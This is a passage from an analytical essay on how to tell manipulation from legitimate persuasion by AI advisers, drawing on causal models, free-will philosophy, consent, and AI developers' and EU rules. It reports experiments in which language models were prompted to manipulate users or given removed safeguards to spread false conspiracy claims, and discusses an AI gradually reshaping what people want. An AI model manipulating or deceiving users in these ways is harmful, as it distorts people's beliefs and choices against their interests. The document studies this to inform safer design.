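Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied more everyday advice. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who asked GPT-4o about matters such as investing, loneliness or data privacy. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics when they suited the conversation. The incentive was harmful in two of these, such as making the user more dependent on the AI, and beneficial in the other two. In the remaining two conditions, the model gave balanced advice. In one condition of each pair, the model tailored its answers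 to the user's personal profile. At each turn, the manipulative versions received three tactics, one each from emotional appeals, social pressure, and tricks of attention such as framing and defaults, and could use one or none.

Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other. A harmful hidden incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief would move in the harmful direction. Since the harmful and beneficial versions had the same instructions about tactics, comparing them mostly tests the effect of the model's aim. The comparison shows that the aim affects what people end up believing, but not whether the influence went through their reasoning or around it.

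One way to study the path is to test whether conversations with more manipulative tactics changed people more. Shen and colleagues scored all the conversations with several existing automated measures of manipulation, ethics and persuasion. Scores for deception, manipulation and unethical strategies had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved (between about −0.05 and 0.04). A general persuasiveness rating correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues found much the same for manipulative cues.

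One explanation is that the tactics made little difference, and people responded to the content of the advice. Another is that the detectors measured the wrong thing, since a tactic in the text is only an attempt to influence the reader by a particular route, and an appeal to fear may not frighten the reader. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers neither removed the tactics while keeping the hidden incentive nor measured participants' fear and understanding separately.

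The labels were hard to apply. Two trained annotators labeled the tactic in each of 98 conversation turns. They chose the same label 55% of the time, and their agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed more, at 0.80, about how strongly the model had pursued its hidden incentive, though they rated only 17 conversations for this.

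## Asking what the principal's choice ultimately depends on

Sorting influences by their route through the mind requires someone to decide which part of the mind counts as reasoning. A test could avoid that decision by treating the mind as a black box and examining only how the principal's choice would have differed in other circumstances. One such test traces the choice to its source, and the influence fails if that source is the adviser. Another checks whether the choice would have changed with the facts and the principal's values, or only with what the adviser wanted.

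### Who is the source of the choice?

The idea of tracing a choice back to its source comes from the debate about free will. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, every choice has causes outside the person who makes it, and it is hard to say what a manipulator does to someone that ordinary causes don't. The same difficulty arises for advisers, because honest and manipulative messages both cause beliefs.

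Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, discuss two cases based on the philosopher Alfred Mele's work. Danny lives in a deterministic universe. He finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny lives the same life and makes the same decision, but a goddess called Diana created him to do so. Thirty years earlier, she worked out which atoms would grow into a man who would keep that wallet, and put them together. Many people think that Manny isn't responsible for the theft. If there is no relevant difference between the two men, Danny isn't responsible either, and determinism rules out free will.

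In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued that there is a difference. They are compatibilists, who think that people can have free will even if determinism is true. They rely on an interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if setting X by hand would change Y. By this standard, Manny's decision causes the theft and so does Diana's. The source of the theft is the cause with the strongest relation to it. A cause X has a stronger relation to Y than another cause W does if it meets two conditions:

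- Reliability under interventions: if the circumstances stay the same, X predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than W does under interventions on W.
- Robustness to circumstances: X goes on predicting Y across a wider range of changes in the circumstances than W does.

Danny would have kept the money in rain or snow, but not if a police officer had appeared. Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, retells another of Deery and Nahmias's examples, in which an exciting phone call from his sister distracts an ordinary man from the wallet. In Manny's case, Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for him to turn his phone off. Her decision predicts the theft in more circumstances than Manny's own decision does, so she is the source. Nothing in Danny's distant past would have steered him back to the wallet, so his own decision is the source of his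 theft. Deery and Nahmias think that people are fully free and responsible only when their own psychology is the source of what they do.

### Advisers that adapt

Suppose an adviser wants a patient to choose surgery. It tells her a frightening story, and if she stays calm, it tries flattery, then an appeal to her family, then other tactics. If it has five tactics, and each works on half of the patients who resisted the earlier ones, then 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of patients will choose surgery. The adviser's aim predicts the patient's choice almost regardless of her mood or what she already knows. She is in much the same position as Manny, and the test identifies the adviser as the source of her choice.

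Now suppose that surgery really is better and a teacher wants the patient to understand the lab report that shows this. If the patient doesn't follow the first explanation, the teacher tries another. With five explanations, each of which works on half of the patients who didn't understand the earlier ones, 97% of patients will understand the report and choose surgery. The teacher's aim is as robust to circumstances as the manipulator's, and for the same reason. Byrnes wants AI systems to care whether people understand, as this teacher does, yet the teacher gets the same result on the test as the manipulator.

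A defender could reply that being the source of someone else's belief isn't wrong, and that good teachers deserve credit for it. That seems right, but then being the source can't be what makes an adviser a manipulator.

The test also misses manipulators that don't adapt. An adviser might send the same frightening story to a million patients and never follow it up. The story would work on some and not on others, so a patient's own temperament might predict her choice better than the adviser's aim does. Deery and Nahmias accept the parallel result for Manny, saying that he could be responsible for the theft if Diana couldn't ensure it. Their critics often replace Diana with a machine or force field that arose by chance and has the same effect on Manny. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls natural forces the typical problem for accounts that explain what is wrong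 by reference to the manipulator. A language model that has picked up frightening phrases from novels, and isn't trying to achieve anything with them, raises a similar problem.

### The boss and the assassin

Deery and Nahmias's two conditions can also conflict. In Tierney and Glick's example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable under interventions. If we changed it to a shooting on Friday, the murder would change to match, whereas the boss decides little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more robust to circumstances. A hired assassin will go to work with a cold, or when her favourite film is on television, while someone who had decided to kill for fun might stay at home. If the assassin fails, the boss can also hire another.

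Tierney and Glick consider several ways to settle who is the source of the murder, and find a problem with each.

| Rule | Source of the murder | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A source must be strongest on both conditions | Neither | Nobody is responsible for the murder, though either of them would have been if they had acted alone |
| Being strongest on one condition is enough | Both | Manny's decision is as reliable under interventions as Diana's, so he is a source too, just like Danny |
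| Reliability under interventions takes priority | The assassin | The boss isn't responsible, merely because he had fewer options |
| Robustness to circumstances takes priority | The boss | In a car crash, the source could be a pothole instead of the distracted driver who hit it |
| Being a source is a matter of degree | Both, to some degree | Manny and Danny are sources to the same degree |

The last rule gives the most natural verdict on the murder, but it removes the difference between Manny and Danny that the account was meant to explain. Someone could restore the difference by requiring everyone's shares to add up to 1, so that Diana's large share leaves less for Manny. Tierney and Glick reply that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together, and that experiments show people don't divide up a fixed total of responsibility. The requirement would also let almost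 any additional cause reduce a person's responsibility.

Another reply is that the boss's order should count as part of the assassin's decision, since it gives her a reason to kill. Her decision would then be at least as robust as his, but she would be the only source and the boss wouldn't be responsible. A modeller could arrange the variables differently to get the right answer, but Tierney and Glick object that this would use a view about responsibility to build the model that was supposed to determine who is responsible.

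The conflict can arise with advisers too. A patient who chooses surgery also chooses a hospital and a date, and changing her decision would change those details. An adviser that only wants her to have surgery has no influence over the details, but its aim may be more robust to changes in circumstances than her decision is. A developer would have to decide whether influence over the details or robustness matters more before the test could produce a result.

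In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that Diana couldn't exist under our laws of nature. Information can't travel faster than light, so nobody can know everything that will affect an event decades from now. They compare her to someone who sets up 5,000 dominoes to switch on a sign in 500 seconds. A solar flare that leaves the sun as the first domino falls can disable the switch just in time, and nobody on Earth could have known it was coming. This may answer the argument against free will, but it doesn't help with advisers, which can watch the patient and adjust what they do without predicting thirty years of her life.

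Tierney and Glick do think the account is useful for deciding where to intervene. If a pothole is the most robust cause of a crash, filling it in may be the best way to prevent another, even though the driver was at fault. Likewise, if an adviser adapts to each patient, changing its aim will probably protect patients better than warning them about particular tactics.

### How people judge someone who was manipulated

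In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested which features of manipulation affect people's judgments. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people in the United States. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman decides he would rather kill Cedric than be scalded.

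Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a human or an animal, whether a human acted deliberately or by accident, or whether that human foresaw how the businessman would react. The table shows the changes that did make a difference. Its figures are averages across the six stories, for versions in which the person in the businessman's position intends the death.

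| Change to the story | Rating before the change | Rating after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A person drugs him in order to cause the death, instead of an animal or object setting him off | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| Someone intends his reaction, instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| They also intend the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| They use a drug or similar means, instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

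The last comparison is the most informative, because the tourist has the same plan in both versions and it succeeds both times. If the tourist provokes the businessman by dropping a nut in his coffee, people still hold the businessman largely responsible. If the tourist uses the drug, the businessman's responsibility rating falls below the middle of the scale. The paper describes the drug as "bypassing" his normal reasoning and the normal way he forms desires.

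They explain the results by robustness to circumstances, much as Deery and Nahmias would. Romeo will find a way round a wall to reach Juliet, but iron filings won't find a way round a card to reach a magnet. An outcome that depends more on one person's intentions usually depends less on another's. This also explains why, in three of the experiments, people held the first person less responsible if the second person intended the outcome too. The first person's effect on the second was significantly larger than the reverse only in the two experiments that involved bypassing.

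These results are some evidence that people care about the route of an influence as well as its source. But Murray and Lombrozo had to decide which processes were "normal", and that is easier to do for a mind-controlling drug than for a frightening story. The story might seem more like the nut, because the patient hears it and then makes up her own mind. The participants were also judging how responsible the victim was for a death. A patient could be fully responsible for choosing surgery and still have a complaint against the adviser that frightened her.

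### Whether the choice follows the facts

Torek suggests instead that the problem with Diana's control is that it doesn't depend on how Manny deliberates. If he had reasoned differently, she would have given him other motives and he would still have kept the wallet. Torek argues that ordinary determinism is different. The best current physical laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so if Danny had deliberated differently, the microscopic state of the universe thirty years earlier would have been different too.

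The same idea separates the teacher from the manipulator. If the patient noticed that the lab report belonged to someone else, a good teacher would stop recommending surgery, whereas the manipulator would try another tactic. This suggests testing what the choice depends on instead of who is its source. Write C(w, v, g) for the patient's choice when w is the state of her body, v is what she cares about and g is the adviser's goal. A strict version of the test requires that

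C(w, v, g) = C(w, v, g′)

for any two goals g and g′, and that her choice changes with w and v whenever the best treatment for her does.

In the treatment example, a lab report showing that surgery is better exists only when surgery is better, but the frightening story would work on any patient. The next table gives the patient's expected utility if an adviser can use only one of these methods. Without advice, she takes medication, which is worth 0.8.

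| What the adviser wants | Genuine lab report | Frightening story |
|---|---|---|
| The better treatment for each patient | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Surgery for everyone | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Medication for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two methods differ only when the adviser wants surgery for everyone. It can then persuade every patient with the story, but only those who need surgery with the report.

Even the report fails the strict test, because an adviser that wants everyone to take medication can hide the report. A method would fail a weaker test only if some goal could make the patient worse off than she would be without advice. The report passes because its lowest value is 0.8, and the story fails because its lowest value is 0.2. The weaker test separates the two methods without a norm of good reasoning, which makes it attractive as a causal test. But the prosecutor who designs an investigation to get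 as many convictions as possible would also pass, because the judge gets as many verdicts right as she would with no investigation.

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander (2017) makes a similar distinction about political argument. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because in ideal conditions it works better for people who are right. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric because they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film an asbestos victim whose life was saved by cancer research the company funded. If the agency wins with documentaries, it is only because it happened to have better film-makers.

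Alexander would use symmetric methods when opponents do, but he doubts that they can make people right more often in the long run. He also acknowledges that the ideal conditions may never occur, and one of his examples shows how argument can fall short of them. Tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into other causes of disease so that people would pay less attention to smoking. The choice of what to study depended on the companies' goal, even though each finding depended on the facts.

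### Does argument favour the truth?

The lab report passes the weaker test only if the adviser can't forge it. If the patient couldn't tell a forgery from a real report, an adviser that wanted surgery for everyone could use forged reports to reduce her expected utility to 0.2, just as it could with the story. Language models can easily invent convincing evidence, so whether argument tends to lead people to the truth depends partly on how well they can detect inventions.

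Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments in 2026 with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's checked claims that were clearly false.

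| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But debunking produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people in the debunking group, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for the theory.

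The facts about each theory were the same whichever side the model took, so the gap between the two groups measures how much belief depended on the model's goal. The gap was about 26 points in the first experiment, 25 in the second and 16 in the third. Requiring accuracy reduced this dependence by more than a third but didn't remove it. Belief still rose by 4.6 points when few of the model's claims were false, perhaps because the model could choose which true claims to mention.

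The requirement hardly affected debunking, but it cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. So truth's advantage came mostly from a limit on what the model said rather than from people's ability to spot bad arguments. Developers can impose such a limit, but someone who wants to mislead people can choose a model without it. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

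People's beliefs did respond to the facts once someone supplied them. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the model had misled them, and had it correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguments for the theories had little effect on them.

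Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, give a further reason not to rely on argument alone. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy. A model that needs many facts to win an argument may run out of true ones, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. But a developer who trains an adviser only to be persuasive can expect it to become less accurate, even if nobody wants it to lie.

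### Frightening people only towards the truth

The test has the most trouble with a well-meaning manipulator, such as an adviser that tells the frightening story only when surgery is better. The patient's choice then follows the facts. It also follows her values if the adviser learns how much she minds having an operation and frightens her only when surgery is better by her own standards. If her body or her values had made medication the better option, the adviser would have kept quiet and she would have chosen medication.

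The strict version of the test still counts this adviser as manipulative, since the patient would have chosen differently if the adviser had wanted surgery for everyone. But the same is true of a patient who takes an honest doctor's word. If that doctor had wanted to perform as many operations as possible, the patient would have agreed to one she didn't need. So the test counts ordinary expert advice as manipulation if we vary the adviser's goal, and counts the frightening story as legitimate if we hold the goal fixed.

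One possible reply is that the trusting patient would stop listening if she learned that the doctor only wanted to operate, whereas the frightened patient might stay frightened. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens inside the patient when she learns something new. In the case of the story, the patient's choice follows the facts because the adviser weighs them, and it would still follow them if she couldn't weigh anything herself. To rule this out, a test has to require that her choice depend on the facts through her own judgment, which brings back the problem of identifying which of her mental processes count as judgment.

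### An uncaused will

Byrnes thinks nobody has found a satisfactory test because the ordinary concept of manipulation is incoherent. In his view, people intuitively trace an action back through its causes until they reach someone's free will, which they imagine has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and see Ahmed as his instrument. But every want has earlier causes. Byrnes's example is ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach, which can make someone feel controlled by their hunger. If a full explanation of any want would seem to undermine a person's freedom in this way, then no choice really starts with the person who makes it.

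He adds that people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" partly to express approval or disapproval. This may be why the popular book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate".

This matters for AI because a very capable system would probably understand the causes of people's choices much better than people do. Byrnes expects that the better such a system could predict someone, the less sense it would see in the idea that they were acting freely, so an instruction not to manipulate them might not restrain it. It could gradually change what people want while describing this as helpful advice. He considers defining agency by an observer's ignorance, much as temperature is useful to someone who can't track every particle. Someone would count as an agent if the observer could predict what they will achieve but not how. But if an AI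 brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips, and the person made a brilliant plan to produce them, they would still be an agent by this definition.

A compatibilist would reply that freedom doesn't require an uncaused will. Danny's decision has causes, but it still affects what he does, and he would have acted differently if he had seen better reasons to return the wallet. On this view, a person is manipulated when their choice has the wrong causes. Murray and Lombrozo's experiments support this as an account of how people think, since participants mostly held the businessman responsible unless someone had bypassed his normal reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo point out that determinism as such doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, and they cite studies in which, in at least some cases, most people said that someone in a deterministic universe could be free and responsible.

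Some of Byrnes's readers made similar points. One described deception without mentioning free will, as telling people false or partly true things that lead them to act on mistaken beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. Another suggested that to want something is to steer towards it, as a control system does when it reduces an error, whatever caused it to steer that way. Byrnes replied that a confused concept can overlap with a precise one, and that arguing about whether they are really the same is pointless. But he maintained that most people imagine wants as uncaused.

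Even if Byrnes is right about what most people imagine, developers could adopt the compatibilist's more precise concept instead. They would then need to know which causes are the right ones. Deery and Nahmias use a single variable for the psychological features that compatibilists think are enough for free will. These include the capacities to reflect on one's desires and to recognise and respond to reasons. The causal model can show whether a choice depends on that variable, but the variable's contents come from a theory of rational agency.

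## Consent and endorsement as the dividing line

Developers could avoid choosing a theory of rational agency by letting the principal decide. On this view, influence is legitimate if she authorises it, however it affects her thinking. A patient who dreads hospitals might tell her adviser to frighten her into surgery if surgery turns out to be better. Few people would then object to the frightening story, although it works the same way as it would without her consent. Consent could also explain why a smoker who asked for something shocking to help him quit has no complaint about a photograph of diseased lungs.

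### Before, during and after

A person can authorise an influence before it happens, accept it knowingly while it happens, or approve of it afterwards. Each of these needs its own variable in the causal diagram. Write P for permission given beforehand, N for what the patient notices about how a message is meant to work, and J for her later judgment of the influence. The new arrows are

P → M, M → N → B and B → J.

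Setting the message M by hand leaves P unchanged but may change N and J. An adviser that needs permission before it sends a message therefore can't use that message to obtain the permission. But if an adviser is rewarded for later approval, its utility depends on J, and the path M → B → J may give it an incentive to create whatever beliefs will make her approve.

Consent can't be necessary for every legitimate influence. Nobody needs permission to tell a stranger that his coat is on fire, and a doctor may mention a worrying test result that the patient didn't ask about. A developer who relies on consent has to decide which influences require it. Requiring it for fear and flattery, but not for information and argument, assumes the distinction between manipulation and legitimate persuasion that consent was supposed to provide.

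Anyone who consults an adviser seems to have implicitly agreed to be informed. But that agreement covers only what people normally expect of an adviser, so it relies on existing norms about good advice.

### Preferences about preferences

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One wants to be rid of it, while the other is happy to have it. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He thought the first addict's will isn't free, because the desire that moves him isn't the one he wants to be moved by.

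Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply a similar idea to AI systems. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, or dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves. Meta-preferences can also be about future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes. People also care how their tastes change. They usually welcome changes that come from knowledge or experience they sought out, but not changes that someone else engineered without their permission.

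Suppose a recommender system shows two people the same cookery videos, and both come to like mushrooms. One had hoped for this, and the other is disturbed by it. The system has the same incentive in both cases and changes their tastes in the same way. Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that causal analysis alone is not enough. They criticise methods such as path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive to change preferences whether or not the user would welcome the change.

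This is slightly too strong, because a wish to like mushrooms is a fact about a person, and a modeller can add a variable for it. The diagram would then distinguish the two viewers, but it wouldn't explain why this variable should take priority over the one for what they want to eat tonight. The philosopher Gary Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt in 1975, arguing that a second-order desire is just another desire and that being about a desire doesn't give it special authority.

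Ashton and Franklin point out that meta-preferences change less often than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. That makes meta-preferences a more convenient guide, though not always a better one. Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may wish all their life that they didn't enjoy it, and an adviser that respected this wish would help preserve the shame.

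Meta-preferences do help with the patient whose adviser praised bravery until she minded surgery less, because they distinguish two cases that a test of accuracy can't. The adviser helped her become who she wanted to be if she had always wanted to be less afraid of operations, but changed her against her will if she saw her caution as part of her character.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it. Film classification already gives viewers a similar warning about content. The system could also tell users what it thinks they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, and let them correct it. However, a system that can predict how each message will change someone has much of what it would need to manipulate them.

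### Permission for an unfamiliar insight

Asking permission works best when people can imagine what they are agreeing to. Suppose an adviser could explain an idea that would change what a patient wants from the rest of her life. To get her permission for that particular change, the adviser would have to describe the idea, and the description might be enough to change her. If the adviser asked only to tell her something important, she wouldn't know what she was permitting. Blanket permission to teach her anything true would cover the idea, but it would also cover a series of true stories chosen to frighten her.

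Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, addresses this problem by judging how a change in values comes about rather than what the person ends up valuing. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. The accompanying essays, *The Value Change Problem*, conclude that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones. An AI adviser therefore can't meet Ammann's standard just by leaving people's values unchanged.

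Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, but suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Their new taste is the same, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Daniel directed the process himself and could have stopped at any time. He chose to follow an inkling of the music's value, although he couldn't have agreed in advance to love jazz with full knowledge of what that would be like.

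Ammann's criterion is partly causal. A modeller can test whether someone could have stopped the process by intervening to set their wish to stop and checking whether the process ends. Daniel passes this test, but Elsa might too, if the cult lets people leave and has ensured that they never want to. Ammann adds that the cult's methods exploit Elsa's psychology, but then somebody has to decide which methods exploit people and which merely affect them.

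In a third, less clear case, a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and Finley becomes obsessed with it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann sees elements of both legitimate and illegitimate change in this case, and accepts that self-determination doesn't settle every case.

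Ammann's criterion also rules out some changes that most people would welcome. If pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful, the criterion would normally forbid pressing it, because nobody could slow down or reverse the change in themselves. Ammann accepts this result because abandoning the criterion could lead to much worse outcomes.

### When people approve afterwards

Later approval avoids the problem of unfamiliar insights, because by then the person knows what the change is like. But the influence may also have changed the standards she uses to judge it. Elsa, who now loves jazz and the cult, would probably say that joining the cult was the best decision of her life. A brainwashed person who approves of the brainwashing answers sincerely, and a test based on later approval would have to accept that answer.

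Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Who's in Charge?* on how people rate such influence in real conversations. They studied Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, or her value judgments or actions less consistent with her values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation might have this potential if the user asked the AI to decide whether she was a good person.

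A language model screened 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and removed those with little relevance. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

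To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when the transcript showed that someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average when someone had acted, or made a value judgment, against their own values.

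The low ratings partly reflect the method, which counted expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values. The high ratings are a more serious problem for using approval as a test. A user who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain about the conversation that persuaded them. Most users in the December sample who had adopted false beliefs said they still held them instead of expressing regret.

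These results show that approval doesn't reliably identify harmful influence. They don't show that people prefer to be disempowered, because users who leave ratings may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

Many of the users had also asked for the influence. When Claude acted as a moral judge, users had nearly always requested its verdict. Others asked what to write to a partner or relative and sent its draft word for word. Some of them regretted it and said the message "wasn't me". They had consented about as explicitly as anyone can, yet they still felt that their actions weren't their own.

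Regret may be better evidence than approval. An adviser that gains from approval has a motive to produce it, but usually has none to make people regret talking to it. So when someone expresses regret, the adviser probably didn't cause it on purpose. But people sometimes regret learning things they needed to know, as a patient might wish she had never seen her lab report.

Developers often bring people's approval into training through preference models, which predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This neither increased nor reduced the share of disempowering answers by much.

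### Influencing the consent itself

Permission given in advance seems safer than later approval, because a message can't change the permission that came before it. But an earlier message can. Suppose 40% of patients would agree to be frightened if the adviser asked them plainly. The adviser spends a week telling them that strong people welcome hard truths, and then 90% agree. In the diagram, an earlier message M₀ affects permission, which affects whether the adviser sends the later one:

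M₀ → P → M.

If M₀ needs permission too, a still earlier message could influence that permission, and so on. Ashton and Franklin recognise this problem. They point out that a recommender could change its users' meta-preferences before obeying them, but they don't know how hard that would be.

Designers can't solve the problem by forbidding all influence on the patient's permission (P), because consent has to be informed. She can't meaningfully agree to hear the frightening story unless she knows roughly what it involves, and she will often learn this from the adviser. Since some influence on her permission is necessary, designers still have to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, now for her permission instead of her belief about the treatments.

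One way to stop the regress is to rely on permission given before the adviser could affect it. A patient might write down which kinds of influence she accepts before she first uses the system. A modeller can state this condition in purely causal terms, since it requires only that no directed path runs from any of the adviser's decisions to P. But the patient has to decide when she knows least about the system, and she may want to change her mind later, like Alice, who told her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and then asked for some. The condition also doesn't stop the company that made the adviser from influencing her permission through advertising.

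Frankfurt thought that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one of them. This may be how people make up their minds, but it doesn't help separate persuasion from manipulation, because a skilled adviser could cause that identification.

Alternatively, an independent adviser with no stake in the patient's answer could explain what the frightening story would do to her and let her decide. The adviser would also influence her permission, but would gain nothing from a particular answer. Incentives can't define manipulation, but they help identify people who have no motive to distort her consent. The adviser must actually be independent, and two AI systems from the same company might not be, because they could share the same goals or make the same mistakes. Someone with nothing to gain can also mislead her by accident.

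Designers could also give people time to reverse their decisions. A patient who agrees to surgery in a panic on Monday may change her mind by Friday, so a waiting period would protect her from acting on temporary fear. It would protect her less if her values had changed for good, and it would not help after the operation.

Repeated reviews can miss gradual change, just as short comparisons with a baseline do. If she approved a five-point monthly increase in her reliance on the adviser, on a scale from 0 to 100, her reliance could be 60 points higher after a year, which she would have rejected at the start. Judging each change by what she would have accepted at the start would prevent this, but it could also block gradual changes like Daniel's.

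### How existing rules draw the line

People help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose consent counts, and Carroll and colleagues see this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI assistants. Companies and lawmakers have had to write rules without such a theory.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, allows Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may also appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under this rule, the photograph of diseased lungs is probably acceptable, because the danger is real and the smoker's alarm fits it. The frightening story probably isn't, because it makes a very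 rare complication seem likely. The rule distinguishes these two cases, which separating reasoning from emotion couldn't do, but whoever applies it has to judge how much fear the danger warrants.

Anthropic defines deception partly by consent, as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Claude can therefore say false things in a role-play that the user requested. Anthropic's definition of manipulation refers to illegitimate means that bypass rational agency but doesn't mention consent, so it is less clear what Claude should do when a patient asks to be frightened. Anthropic admits that the line can be complicated and asks Claude to use its understanding of human ethics.

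OpenAI puts more weight on people's ability to decide for themselves. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises OpenAI's guidance for its models around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

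*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's new guidance on a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it mustn't act as if the user had already made the choice it predicts. An adviser therefore can't treat the patient's predicted thanks, or its prediction of what she would conclude after ideal reflection, as consent. Mowshowitz thinks the guidance is solid overall, but complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

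Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article distinguish these techniques from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

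One of the Act's conditions is causal, since it compares the person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. But the lab report and the frightening story both meet that condition, so the other conditions have to separate them, and those depend on what counts as a manipulative technique or an informed decision. The ban might still not cover the story if it led the patient to the right treatment, because it might not cause significant harm.

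### Would it still work if she knew?

Anthropic also tells Claude to treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. A related but more clearly causal test, based on Strudler's account of hidden influence, is whether the message would still have changed the patient's choice if she had known how it was meant to work.

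Write C(m) for the treatment she chooses after message m. Write C(m, do(N = full)) for her choice after the same message if someone also made sure that she fully understood how it was meant to influence her. The message passes if

C(m, do(N = full)) = C(m).

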